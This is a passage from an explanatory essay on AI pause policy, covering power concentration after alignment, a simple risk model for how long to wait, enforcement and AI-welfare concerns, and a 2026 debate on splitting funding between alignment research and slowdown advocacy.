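The organisers of a pause can also make it less likely to become permanent, for instance by agreeing in advance on what evidence would end it. *AI pause can be the best course of action* sensibly recommends evaluating the best pause that advocates could realistically get, rather than one designed without regard for side effects.

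### Problems that alignment leaves

Delay could be useful even if alignment is easy, because solving alignment gives more power to whoever directs the AI. Vitalik Buterin describes the fear that a small group in one country would decide who gets to be a first-class or second-class citizen of the new world. He also warns that people who are sure they are right may destroy something whose defenders have equally good reasons for their own view. A successful alignment project could give one such group the means to do so.

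Bostrom's formula can include the risk of a lasting tyranny if tyranny counts as equally bad as death. Suppose the chance of a fatal alignment failure is 5 percent, and research removes a tenth of it each year. If this were the only risk, launching immediately would be best. If there is also a 20 percent chance of tyranny, and government safeguards reduce it at the same rate, the total risk starts at 25 percent and the best wait is about 2.8 years.

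A pause in AI development might not reduce the risk of concentrated power. Somebody would have to enforce it, and Bostrom warns that the enforcement could itself push the world towards totalitarianism. If governments exempted their own security agencies, AI development could also move into military hands, where the public would see less of it. The risk therefore depends on who controls AI during the pause as well as after it.

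If some AI systems can suffer or have interests of their own, companies could create an enormous number of beings that matter morally before anyone has worked out how people should treat them. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, one participant suggests that companies under less pressure to race would talk to their AIs more and do more for their welfare. The same person disagrees with two opponents of a pause who fear that it would give governments and committees more power. A pause in developing new systems wouldn't automatically help existing ones, since companies could keep using them just as heavily.

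The usual reply is that people could solve these problems after superintelligence arrives, with much better advice. That works for mistakes people can correct later, but it is a much weaker answer to the question of who controls the first superintelligence, because that group might be able to prevent anyone from changing the arrangement. Advice from an AI could also change people's values in ways they wouldn't have accepted beforehand. These are good reasons to have some political safeguards ready before superintelligence arrives, but they don't show that every moral question about AI has to be settled first.

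### Funding alignment or a slowdown

People who want to reduce the risk have to divide limited money and time between alignment and slowing AI down. Alexander says a global pause needs public awareness, politicians who understand the problem, and technology for verifying a treaty. The fallback, in which careful companies use their lead for last-minute safety work, needs companies that take alignment seriously, a large lead, and good alignment teams, he says. He thinks people concerned about AI neglected the pause plan until about 2023 and now neglect the fallback.

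Slowdown advocacy and alignment research also make each other more valuable. In Gan's model, the protection people get from a delay is its length in months multiplied by the safety yield. Making the delay 10 percent longer therefore adds as much protection as making the research 10 percent more productive, and if either the delay or the yield is zero, there is no protection. Money should go wherever it buys the larger proportional improvement. That could be slowdown advocacy if very few people are doing it, or alignment research if the advocacy has almost no chance of success.

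*How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026) presents a debate the two held in November. They exchanged statements privately and revised them until both were satisfied. They say they convinced each other on many points and that their positions "converged a lot".

cousin_it began from the side of activism to slow the race. According to Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), a tongue-in-cheek summary written by an AI, the case was that such activism is undervalued and should get somewhat more money. AI companies move faster than society can respond, and outsiders can make a technology safer without working on it. The example was Ralph Nader, who campaigned successfully for safer cars without ever working on car technology.

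The other statement, presumably Herd's, was that the answer depends on the particular project. It used simple mathematical models and linked to a spreadsheet where readers could enter their own estimates. According to Barlark, the exchange ended with a recommendation to work urgently on alignment, on a slowdown, and on better ways to choose between them.

The exchange also addressed the worry that some alignment work does harm, because fixing the visible faults of current models may leave people with fewer warning signs and make them less cautious. But deliberately leaving faults in place until the last minute would be reckless. Another suggestion was that, ideally, fewer than 5 percent of alignment staff at AI companies and a larger share of capability staff would resign in public protest. The share of alignment staff would be small because only the optimists would remain if everyone who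 was worried left.

They still seem to have disagreed about where the next grant should go. cousin_it would move some money to slowdown activism in general, while Herd would judge each project separately. Herd's top priority was to find out whether alignment results on today's models are evidence about superhuman ones, which is mostly guesswork now. If they are, more alignment work of the current kind is a good investment. If they aren't, researchers need different methods and probably much more time, and the case for funding a slowdown is stronger.
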